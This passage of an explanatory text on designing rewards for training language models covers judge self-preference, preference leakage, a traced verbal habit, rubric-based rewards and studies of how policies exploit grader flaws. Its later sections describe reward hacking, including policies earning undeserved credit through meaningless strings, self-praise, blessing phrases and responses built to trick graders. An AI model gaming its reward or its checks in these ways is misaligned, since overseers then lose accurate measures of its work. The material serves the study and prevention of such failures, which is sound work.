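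HealthBench has no program to check the verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the standard. After accounting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself more than 4 points out of 100 above that standard and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11, while the Llama models showed no such pattern. Criteria about communication were more vulnerable to this bias than criteria about accuracy. In the tests with checkable criteria, a committee of judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. Judging one criterion at a time, which is the remedy for halo, slightly increased self-preference.

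Much of the bias seems to depend on style and labels. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to select constraints for a story from a shared pool and then judge the selections, which contained none of the models' own prose. When the judges did not know who had made each selection, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Labels are easy to remove from leaflets, but removing them would not prevent any bias caused by the leaflets' style.

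### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour another model trained on the judge's writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same small model on answers from different teachers, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each teacher then judged the students against each other. Suppose each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins, while the other judge gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, so the leakage score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%.

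| Relation between the judge and the author of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The author had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These scores come from one pair of teachers and a 7-billion-parameter student. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as teachers, the same student's leakage score was about zero, so relatedness doesn't always cause a bias. The models are old, and current ones may give quite different figures. The score also depended on the training method, falling from 23.6% to 5.2% when students learned from a teacher's choices between answers instead of imitating its answers.

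The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified the teacher 82.4% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Asking the judges whether they recognise a text is therefore a poor test, and it is more informative to score neutral rewrites or use an unrelated judge.

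A leaflet developer might train the policy to imitate one model's leaflets and then use that model as the judge. GRPO would cancel any bonus that all the rollouts received equally. But if the judge gave higher scores to the rollouts closest to its own style, training would push the policy further towards that style, whether or not it helped patients.

### How a liking for goblins spread

Developers often select high-scoring rollouts and train a later model to imitate them. The selected texts contain whatever the grader favoured, but nothing in them identifies the grader or the reason for the score. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one habit through this process.

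ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and undercut pretension. During training, a reward signal encouraged this style. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for them to be included in the search. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed especially alarming at the time.

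The habit grew with GPT-5.4. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including the remark that ovens are "filthy little goblins".

The instruction to be playful could have caused some of this even if the reward had no fault. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the grader was a person, a reward model or a judge.

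The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred, and describes a loop that could strengthen it. The reward favours playful outputs, some of which contain goblins, so goblins become more common in the rollouts. Some of these rollouts are then used for fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to mention goblins. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This evidence fits the loop, but OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without those examples, so we don't know how much the loop added.

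OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures then fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before OpenAI found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy setting but mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* prints the instruction. It limits what the model writes in Codex but doesn't undo what the model learned. A word filter also can't catch a playful habit that nobody has noticed yet.

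### Comparing rewards with and without a feature

Other developers can use OpenAI's comparison if they have kept their rollouts and scores:

1. Choose a feature that a program can detect, such as a word or phrase.
2. Group the scored rollouts by prompt, and keep the prompts that have rollouts both with and without the feature.
3. For each prompt, subtract the average reward without the feature from the average reward with it.
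4. Average these differences over the dataset, then repeat for other datasets and for each part of the reward separately.

Suppose the reward for a leaflet includes a judge's score for tone, and the designer suspects that the judge gives higher scores to leaflets that say "don't worry". The policy has written eight versions of each of three leaflets.

| Leaflet | Average with the phrase | Average without it | Difference |
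|---|---|---|---|
| Hay fever tablet | 8.0 (6 versions) | 7.5 (2 versions) | +0.5 |
| Antibiotic | 7.0 (4 versions) | 6.4 (4 versions) | +0.6 |
| Blood thinner | 5.5 (2 versions) | 5.1 (6 versions) | +0.4 |

The average difference is 0.5 points. If we ignored the prompts and compared all 12 versions that contain the phrase with the 12 that don't, the averages would be 7.25 and 5.93, a gap of 1.32. Most of that gap exists because versions of the hay fever leaflet tend to contain more reassurance and also score higher.

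Repeating the comparison across datasets shows whether the pattern is consistent. If the phrase made no difference and each dataset were equally likely to lean either way, at least three of four datasets would show a positive difference 31% of the time, and at least 16 of 21 would do so only 1.3% of the time. The share in the goblin case was 76.2%, which equals 16 of 21, but OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the differences.

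Even a consistent difference doesn't prove that the phrase caused the higher scores, because versions with "don't worry" might also explain side effects better. A language model can add or remove the phrase so that the text can be scored again, but it may change other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by planting spelling mistakes in film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6, which made it look as though the opening vowel had lowered the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again. The score stayed at −5.6, so the vowel had made no difference.

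Comparing the first rewrite with the second cancels the rewriter's side effects if they are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the feature. When Reber and colleagues applied this correction to widely used reward models, the apparent effect of length shrank so much that some reported "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the simpler comparison.

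The designer also has to think of a feature before testing it. *BiasReducer* (2026) starts from seven known attributes, most of which a developer might list in advance, such as length and confidence, but a developer would not have listed goblins. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for unknown preferences by generating possible explanations for a reward model's scores and testing them on altered answers. It produced six candidates from 50 pairs of answers. Neither approach can find a preference for something absent from the outputs it examines, even if the policy discovers that feature later in training.

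A designer who knows that a phrase raises the reward can't tell from that how common the phrase will become or whether the judge is wrong to favor it. Patients who read "don't worry" may be calmer and more likely to finish their antibiotics, or they may ignore a symptom that should worry them. To find out, the designer would have to give patients versions with and without the phrase.

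## Writing a reward as separate checks

Suppose a judge gives a leaflet 8 out of 10, and the developer suspects that the phrase "don't worry" earned some of those points. The developer can't tell from the score alone. If the reward is instead built from separate checks, the developer can see which ones the leaflet passed, correct a faulty criterion, and use a program for any check that a program can decide. The results are then summed because GRPO needs a single reward for each rollout.

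### The weighted share of criteria met

Suppose a rubric has $k$ criteria. Let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the rollout meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues define the reward as

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

A rubric for the leaflet might give 3 points for stating the maximum daily dose, 2 for explaining what to do after a missed dose, and 1 for explaining how to store the tablets. A rollout that meets the first and third criteria receives (3 + 1) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 4/6 ≈ 0.67.

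A rubric can also deduct points for harmful errors. Suppose this one deducts 2 points if the leaflet tells patients to double their next dose. Adding up all the weights would give a denominator of 3 + 2 + 1 − 2 = 4, so a leaflet that avoided the error but said nothing about missed doses would receive full marks (4/4). Dividing by the sum of only the positive weights is safer. That leaflet then still scores 0.67, and one that also makes the error scores (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33.

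The designer could instead award 2 points for avoiding the error, as Gunjal and colleagues did in their experiments. GRPO produces the same advantages either way, because adding the same number to every score in a group, or dividing every score by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. But a criterion written as a penalty may need rewording. One criterion in Gunjal and colleagues' published data, with a weight of −1, reads "Does not mention the risks" of correcting a patient's blood chemistry too quickly. With a positive weight, it would reward the omission.

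A weighted sum also lets success on one check make up for failure on another. A leaflet that gives only the maximum dose scores 3/6, the same as one that covers missed doses and storage but leaves out the maximum dose, though few pharmacists would consider the two equally good.

### How to write a criterion

"The leaflet gives clear advice about missed doses" is a poor criterion because the judge has to decide which advice is right and what counts as clear. Suppose the manufacturer's text tells patients to take a missed tablet when they remember it, unless the next one is due within six hours, and never to take two together. The designer can then replace the criterion with three precise ones.

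| The leaflet tells the reader to... | What does not count |
|---|---|
| take a missed tablet on remembering it, if the next is more than six hours away | "Ask your pharmacist" without the instruction |
| skip the missed tablet if the next is due within six hours | "Skip it if it is nearly time for the next one" |
| never take two tablets together | A general warning about overdoses |

Each row contains one claim, so a leaflet that gets two claims right receives partial credit and the developer can see which one it missed. The judge can quote the sentence that meets each criterion and no longer needs to know anything about the medicine.

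*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a criterion *constitutive* if a judge can apply it using only the criterion and the response, and *presupposing* if the judge has to supply the knowledge needed to apply it. "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" is constitutive, whereas "provides a scientifically accurate explanation" is presupposing. When four judges' verdicts were compared with Claude Sonnet 4's, the average kappa was 0.72 for constitutive criteria and 0.61 for presupposing ones. Agreement was lower on presupposing criteria for all four judges, but the size of the gap is uncertain because only 59 of the 5,386 verdicts involved such criteria.

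Some criteria need evidence that the output doesn't contain. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a judge that grades web pages from their source code and screenshots. Rubrics made its scores agree better with people's, but reading the code still could not reliably show whether a form rejects invalid entries, because that depends on what happens when the page runs. A criterion about the form should therefore specify that the evidence is the result of submitting an invalid entry.

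Criteria should also measure different things. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which grades coding agents before they finish a task, instructs the model that writes its rubrics not to split one dimension into several just to fill the list. Overlapping criteria unintentionally give extra weight to what they share. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' medical examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The rubric awards 5 points for using the right formula and 3 more for showing the calculation. An answer that does one will usually do the other, so the arithmetic is worth 8 of the 22 positive points, while the recommended dose is worth 5.

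A criterion affects training only when some rollouts in a group meet it and others don't. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the prompts and rubrics on which the starting policy passed between 20% and 50% of the time. Without this filter, the trained model scored 69.7 instead of 76.5 on the hard prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark. Moving the range to 10–30% or 40–60% made much less difference. The filter uses the starting policy's pass rates, so a criterion that separates rollouts at the beginning may stop doing so later in the run.

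Zhang and colleagues looked for criteria that separate rollouts by having a model compare a stronger model's answer with the policy's and turn the differences into criteria. Writing criteria from the stronger answer alone lowered the score by 5.4 points on the same hard prompts. But the comparison can also turn a harmless habit of the stronger model into a requirement. *Before the Rollout Ends* includes a useful instruction for such cases, that legitimate ties should remain ties.

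Precise criteria move judgement from the judge to whoever writes them. Zhang and colleagues show a rubric for a web form that requires a method called `getErrorMessage()`, although the user had asked only for a form to edit a profile. Judges would probably agree on whether the method is there, and would fail good forms that lack it. The bicarbonate rubric requires a recommendation of about 150 units over four hours because the reference answer gave that figure. If another cautious dose would also be sound, the judge cannot credit it.

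### What Rubrics as Rewards compared

Gunjal and colleagues presented experiments at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 in which language models wrote all the training rubrics except in one comparison. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions with reference answers. GPT-4o turned the medical answers into rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and GPT-4o-mini judged its answers.

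The researchers compared the rubrics with three main alternatives. In the first, a judge rated each answer from 1 to 10. In the second, the same judge was also given the reference answer. In the third, the judge applied the same four generic criteria, such as being concise, to every question. The best rubric reward clearly beat the plain rating, especially on HealthBench, but only slightly beat the rating with a reference answer. The generic criteria also did worse than the specific rubrics, and the researchers attribute this to the generic criteria missing what each question required.

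A smaller experiment helps separate the effects of the list and the reference answer. The researchers trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
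| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into criteria added another 4.2. About two thirds of the improvement came from giving the judge better evidence. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric significantly outperformed rating with a reference answer, but the difference in the table is 0.3 points. Differences of a point or so probably mean little, because what appears to be the same set-up scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another.

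In that second comparison, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the criteria about common mistakes left the score unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this may be because it is hard for a model writing a rubric to predict another model's typical errors. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. A designer with limited time is therefore probably better off making sure the criteria cover the right things before adjusting their weights.

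Rubrics also seemed to help weaker judges, though not consistently. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, adding criteria raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With a 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the score went from 24.9% to 25.0%.

The HealthBench results may be inflated because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training rollouts and the final answers. A policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes in training could also have gained from them in the test. Physicians wrote the test criteria, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it. GPQA-Diamond avoids the problem because its answers are known, and the gain there was much smaller.

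The models that wrote the rubrics also added criteria that the reference answers don't support. One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (apparently a mangled "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The reference answer is one sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. From this, o3-mini produced seven criteria with 24 positive points in total. The reference answer supports only one of them, worth 5 points. Another gives 4 points for explaining how "immulcifiers" work.

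Developers had also used checklists in preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. Gunjal and colleagues cite *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) as an example. When a developer prepares the pairs in advance, the checklist only has to rank existing answers, and people can inspect the rankings before training starts. A policy trained with GRPO keeps writing new answers for the judge, so it has more chances to find ones that the judge overrates.

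### Adding up verdicts or asking for one score

Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning a specific rubric into a reward. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion, and the formula adds up the weights of those it meets. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the answer and the whole list, is told to consider the criteria "holistically", and gives one rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did better overall.

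This result is awkward for anyone who hoped that rubrics would make the reward measurable, because the rating no longer records which criteria the answer met. A reassuring tone can raise the rating even if no criterion mentions tone. The judge also combines all the criteria in one overall impression, so the halo effect can return. Such a reward would not satisfy even the weaker form of the rule unless the judge also had to give a verdict and evidence for each criterion, and the rating had to follow from them.

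The judge may have done better because it could consider things that a sum leaves out. A leaflet might state the right maximum dose in one section and contradict it in another. A judge looking only for the correct figure could pass the leaflet on that criterion, while a judge rating the whole text could treat the contradiction as serious. If so, the remedy might be a better criterion. Under the instructions in *Before the Rollout Ends*, the rubric writer states in advance what doesn't count as evidence and how far a contradiction limits the score.

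The sum may also have had poor weights. Gunjal and colleagues chose them by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. They say fixed weights may be brittle but are easier to interpret, and they leave the choice to the developer. They compared only this sum with a judge's rating, so a sum with other weights might have matched the rating.

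The runs also lasted only 300 steps, ending well before use of the manipulative strategy rose sharply in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so they might not have exposed a similar weakness in an overall rating. Implicit aggregation is the better choice on this study's evidence, but that evidence does little to show which reward would remain reliable for longer.

### A program wherever one will do

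Many rubrics mix criteria that a program could check with criteria that require judgment. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* calls a criterion *mechanical* if a program can compute the answer from the text of the response, as with word counts, forbidden terms and arithmetic. For these criteria, its judge writes and runs a short Python program and may cite only the results the program returns. For *semantic* criteria, such as relevance, the judge relies on its own reasoning. The judge also decides which criteria need a program, so it can mistake a mechanical criterion for a semantic one and guess at an answer that a program could have computed.

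In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fix more of this in advance. They trained a model to answer questions about images, such as what time a clock shows or how many objects are on a table. A label on each criterion determines whether a program or a judge checks it. If the correct time is 14:30, a language model called the *extractor* finds the time in the trained model's answer, and a program compares it with 14:30.

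The design also limits what each model sees. The extractor never sees the correct time, because it might copy that time instead of reading the one in the response. Neither the extractor nor the judge sees the image, because they might work out the right answer themselves and credit a response that never gave it. For the leaflet, an extractor could list the children's doses in the rewrite without seeing the manufacturer's figures, and a program could then compare the list with those figures.

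Yu and colleagues also exclude checks in which the program is exact but the extractor makes the actual judgement. For a criterion such as "the man in the red hat stands to the left of the bicycle", a rubric writer could have the extractor answer true or false and then have a program check for the word "true". To prevent this, their programs may only compare values that appear in the response, such as a time, a list or a position in the image.

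Their way of combining verdicts gives a rollout zero reward if it fails an essential criterion, so minor successes can't make up for a serious failure. In the small leaflet rubric, making the maximum dose essential would reduce the score of a leaflet that omits it from 0.5 to zero, whatever the leaflet says about storage. But if every rollout fails the criterion, they all receive zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

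Another part of the formula is more questionable. When a criterion has a numerical score, good answers can get similar scores, so Yu and colleagues stretch the scores within each group. If all of them are above a threshold, the lowest becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. But they count any stretched score of at least 0.5 but below 1 as only partly meeting the criterion, and a rollout that partly meets two essential criteria receives zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a rollout that scores 0.92 on two essential criteria would receive zero if the best rollouts in its group scored 0.98 on both.

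Yu and colleagues compared this reward with one that checks only the final answer, using three sets of training questions. They averaged the model's scores over 15 benchmarks, and its average before training was 73.5.

| Training questions | Final answer only | Separate criteria | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | 1.3 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | 1.7 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | 0.8 |

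The gains are consistent but small. For each run, the researchers reported scores from the saved version of the model that did best on these same benchmarks. This makes all the scores somewhat optimistic, although it treats both methods alike.

Their audit of the grader gives clearer evidence for each precaution. They wrote 1,000 bad responses, including some with no final answer, some that were wrong but plausible, and some written to trick the grader. Then they measured how often the grader gave undeserved credit.

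| Grader | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer: undeserved credit | Wrong but plausible: undeserved credit | Trick responses: undeserved credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Sees the correct values | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No comparison program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The four versions are almost equally accurate on ordinary responses, and the one without a program is slightly ahead. A designer who tested only on these responses would have no reason to include the program or hide the answers.

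The criteria that the program handles still depend on judgement. The program can compare two times correctly and still give undeserved credit if a response has tricked the extractor into reporting a time that the response never gave as its answer. In the full design, trick responses received undeserved credit on 21.4% of the criteria handled by the program, compared with 13.7% of those left to the judge. About 39% of the criteria in the data for training this grader had no program. Language models also wrote the rubrics, and the accuracy figures measure agreement with the combined verdicts of other models.

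### Rewriting prompts so that answers can be graded

The leaflet can be checked against the manufacturer's text, but many prompts have no such reference text. "Explain machine learning" has so many good answers that a rubric will either be vague or penalise most of them. Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, therefore change the prompt as well as the rubric.

One method starts by collecting answers from several strong models and extracting the key points. A model picks one or two of these points and writes a narrower question whose answer depends on them. Another step rejects questions that give the answer away or contradict themselves. A model writes the rubric only after this filtering.

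One user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. When a model narrowed this question without key points, the result was a question about the upper limit in a particular medical society's 2018 guideline. The rubric required a specific figure and credit to the guideline. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so the policy would have learned nothing. With key points, the question was about a sports doctor reviewing a powerlifter's unusually high test result. Ten of the 13 criteria, such as ruling out natural causes, separated good answers from worse ones.

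Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 rewritten prompts. They compared it with models trained in other ways on IFEval's simple instructions and Arena-Hard's comparisons of overall quality.

| Training | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 84.0 | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Constraints that a program can check | 89.4 | 63.8 | 42.5 |
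| Rubrics with the original prompts | 80.4 | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Rubrics with rewritten prompts | 82.3 | 76.5 | 58.9 |

The model trained on programmatic constraints got better at what the programs measured and worse at everything else in the table, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict. Rubrics didn't guarantee an improvement either, since with the original prompts the model did worse than before on all three measures.

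The improvement with rewritten prompts doesn't seem to come only from pleasing a judge, because the score also rose from 64.5 to 68.8 on MuSR, a story-reasoning test with fixed correct answers. This was a single run, so part of the difference may be chance.

The training judge, Qwen3-235B, was still lenient. Human annotators disagreed with 17 of its verdicts in a sample of 100, and in 16 of those cases it had passed a response that should have failed. The annotators had seen the judges' verdicts before deciding, so the true error rate could be higher. Replacing Qwen3-235B with a much smaller judge hardly changed the trained model's quality, which suggests that precise criteria reduce the need for a powerful judge.

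A rubric written for one prompt can also omit faults that matter for every prompt. In a separate test with a shopping assistant, prompt-specific criteria raised the average helpfulness score from 54.8 to 69.7, but the rate of invented product numbers rose from 11.3% to 29.5%. Adding five criteria that applied to every prompt cut that rate to 7.7% and left helpfulness at 68.8.

Most of the judgement left in this method is in the key points and the criteria that models derive from them. For a complaint to a film company about blurry footage, one criterion required the reply to offer a full refund and compensation for lost revenue, which two of the four sampled replies did. The criterion is a single, clear requirement that separates the replies, and a judge can apply it without outside knowledge, but it is still a model's opinion about how generous the company should be.

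### Compiling criteria into code

A developer can also try to remove the judge from training by having a language model translate each criterion into a program. The program runs in milliseconds, and the developer can inspect it.

*Codifying the Judge* (2026) combines many such programs into a committee. When the model that wrote the programs worked from a rubric, the committee's accuracy rose from 66.6% to 81.1% on the JudgeLM dataset, fell slightly from 71.5% to 70.4% on PandaLM, and hardly changed on a third dataset. Although the programs are deterministic, their accuracy also depended on which model wrote them. On the Prometheus dataset, programs by GPT-4o reached 82.2% and programs by Claude Opus 4.6 reached 88.8%.

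In the blog article *Compiling the Subjective*, Chauhan (2026) describes Judge Code-guided RL. Before training begins, a coding model turns the criteria for each prompt into scoring functions, which then supply the reward. Chauhan reports that the resulting policy scored 70.05 on creative-writing benchmarks, compared with 72.72 for a policy trained with a generative reward model, and that training was more than twice as fast.

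The method can save more time by scoring each rollout on only one of nine criteria, because a randomly chosen criterion gives the right score on average. In the small leaflet rubric, suppose the developer picks a criterion with a probability proportional to its weight. The leaflet that meets the first and third criteria then passes with a probability of 3/6 + 1/6 = 0.67, which is its score on the full rubric. But each individual result is either 0 or 1, so the policy receives a much noisier signal.

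Chauhan objects that the proof assumes independent sampling, but real criteria often overlap. Overlap would not change the average in this example, because the probability of passing depends only on the weights and which criteria the leaflet meets. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, is a more serious problem, because an unbiased score divided by a noisy estimate of its spread may be biased.

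Translating a quality into code is the harder problem. Chauhan calls the execution of these programs non-hackable but doubts that code can capture a quality such as "emotional resonance". A coding model asked to try will still return a program, perhaps one that counts words for feelings, and the policy can learn to use more of those words. For the leaflet, "easy to read" might become a limit on average sentence length. A policy could meet that limit by cutting the instructions for missed doses into fragments that leave out which tablet to skip.

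A reward computed by code can still rest on an evaluator's impression. In *RLAR* (2026), language-model agents choose or build a grader to suit each query. They may write a program that checks the answer, or find an existing reward model and write a Python function that runs it. In both cases, the training system calls a function and receives a number. But if the function runs a reward model, the number still reflects any bias toward lists or length that the model has learned.

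## Testing the grader before and during training

A reward made of separate criteria is easier to inspect than a single score, but someone still has to inspect it. Before training, it takes a few hours of sampling to find an easily exploited judge or a badly weighted criterion. During training, the policy starts to produce outputs that nobody saw at the start, so the developer also needs measurements that don't come from the training judge.

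### Which flaw a policy exploits first

Every judge accepts some bad outputs. From a list of them, a developer can't tell which will matter, because training can only reinforce an output that the policy actually writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore combine two measurements. One is $p$, the share of rollouts in which the starting policy produces a particular kind of bad output. The other is the judge's false-positive rate on that kind of output. If each training step uses $N$ rollouts, the flaw's *exposure* is

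$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

This is the average number of undeserved rewards that the flaw earns per step at the start of training.

Suppose a training step uses 256 rollouts. One kind of bad output makes up 2% of them and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, so its exposure (the expected number accepted per step) is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 3.1. Another kind makes up 0.5% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so its exposure is about 1.2. The policy should exploit the first kind sooner because it is rewarded more than twice as often, although a developer who tested only the judge would worry more about the second.

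Lyu and colleagues tested this by training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. A judge compared each answer with the known one and supplied the reward, while a hidden program recorded which answers were correct. They tracked 14 kinds of output that contain no mathematics, such as meaningless strings and bare claims to be right. The untrained model almost never wrote these (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they added them in a short round of fine-tuning. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning examples, depending on the starting model. The same kind of output was common in some runs and rare in others, while a given judge's error rate on it stayed the same.

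In 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges, the policy exploited a flaw. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest frequency in only two. In six other runs, the researchers planted two flaws, one more common and the other more acceptable to the judge, much as in the example above. Ranking the flaws by exposure correctly predicted which one the policy would exploit in all six. In one of these runs, the more common flaw had an exposure of 3.33, compared with 1.35 for the other, and the policy was exploiting it by step 60.

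A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. One judge was right about 97.9% of ordinary answers, yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. When its parent model, which was right 93.3% of the time, was the judge, policies exploited it in only one run of three.

Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the first exploitation began at about step 280 divided by the exposure, or around step 90 for an exposure of 3.1. No flaw with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps. In the six runs with two planted flaws, exploitation began earlier, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

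A flaw with low exposure can still become dominant later. Once most rollouts in a group share one flaw, GRPO compares them mainly with each other, and only an output that the judge accepts more often will score above the average. In three of the six runs, a rarer flaw that the judge accepted more often appeared later and had replaced the first by step 300. Blocking a flaw with a rule doesn't prevent exploitation for long either. When the researchers repeated two runs with the dominant flaw blocked, the policy exploited a different one, with delays of only 10 and 20 steps.

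### Why hard prompts carry more risk

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and none on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. GRPO may explain this, because it reinforces an accepted response more strongly when fewer responses in its group are accepted. A trick is therefore reinforced most on prompts where the policy rarely gets a reward legitimately. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems and about two thirds of the responses to easy ones, so an accepted response had an advantage of about 1.9 in a hard group but only about 0.7 in an easy one.

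Removing the hard prompts would lose a lot, because a correct answer also has the largest effect on those prompts. A developer can instead measure exposure on them separately and read the rewarded outputs from those prompts first.

This evidence comes from one small policy, short runs and mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Without planted flaws, no policy exploited anything within 300 steps. The main runs replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples with planted text, far more than most developers would include by accident, but the runs with two flaws replaced under 4%. The judges were mostly small too. Two were newer and larger. Qwen3.6-35B accepted one meaningless string on 84.7% of the problems but almost nothing else, and Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of the 14 kinds of string on more than 1.5%.

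Measuring exposure takes few samples. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 from each starting model, about 5% of the rollouts in one training run. For the leaflet, a developer could measure how often the starting policy copies the whole dosage table to the end of a confusing text, and how often the clarity judge passes such a text. But developers can measure exposure only for flaws that somebody has thought of.

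### Judges with a planted bias

A real judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows exactly when a policy starts to exploit one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a testbed called CHERRL, in which they plant the bias themselves. The reward is

$$\text{reward} = \text{ordinary judge's score} + 0.5\,b$$

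where $b$ is 1 if the output contains a chosen feature and 0 if not. The researchers can then follow the ordinary score separately and see when the policy begins to chase the bonus.

Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on health questions and on general instructions, with four planted biases: certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular layout. In six of the eight combinations of task and bias, the policy learned to exploit the bias. They suggest that in the other two, the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in time, which would fit the idea of exposure.

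The timing depended on whether the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones. The researchers measured this with an *odds ratio* over the first 60 steps. For example, if "don't worry" appeared in 30% of good leaflets and 20% of poor ones, the odds ratio would be (0.3/0.7) / (0.2/0.8) = 1.7. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in poor answers.

| Prompts | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
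|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

On both sets of prompts, a higher ratio went with earlier hacking. A likely reason is that when training reinforces good answers, it also reinforces whatever accompanies them, so the feature becomes more common before the bonus has much effect. If so, a single measurement of exposure at the start would underestimate such a feature, and repeating the measurement after the first few dozen steps would be worthwhile. The evidence is inconclusive because it comes from only six runs of one small model.

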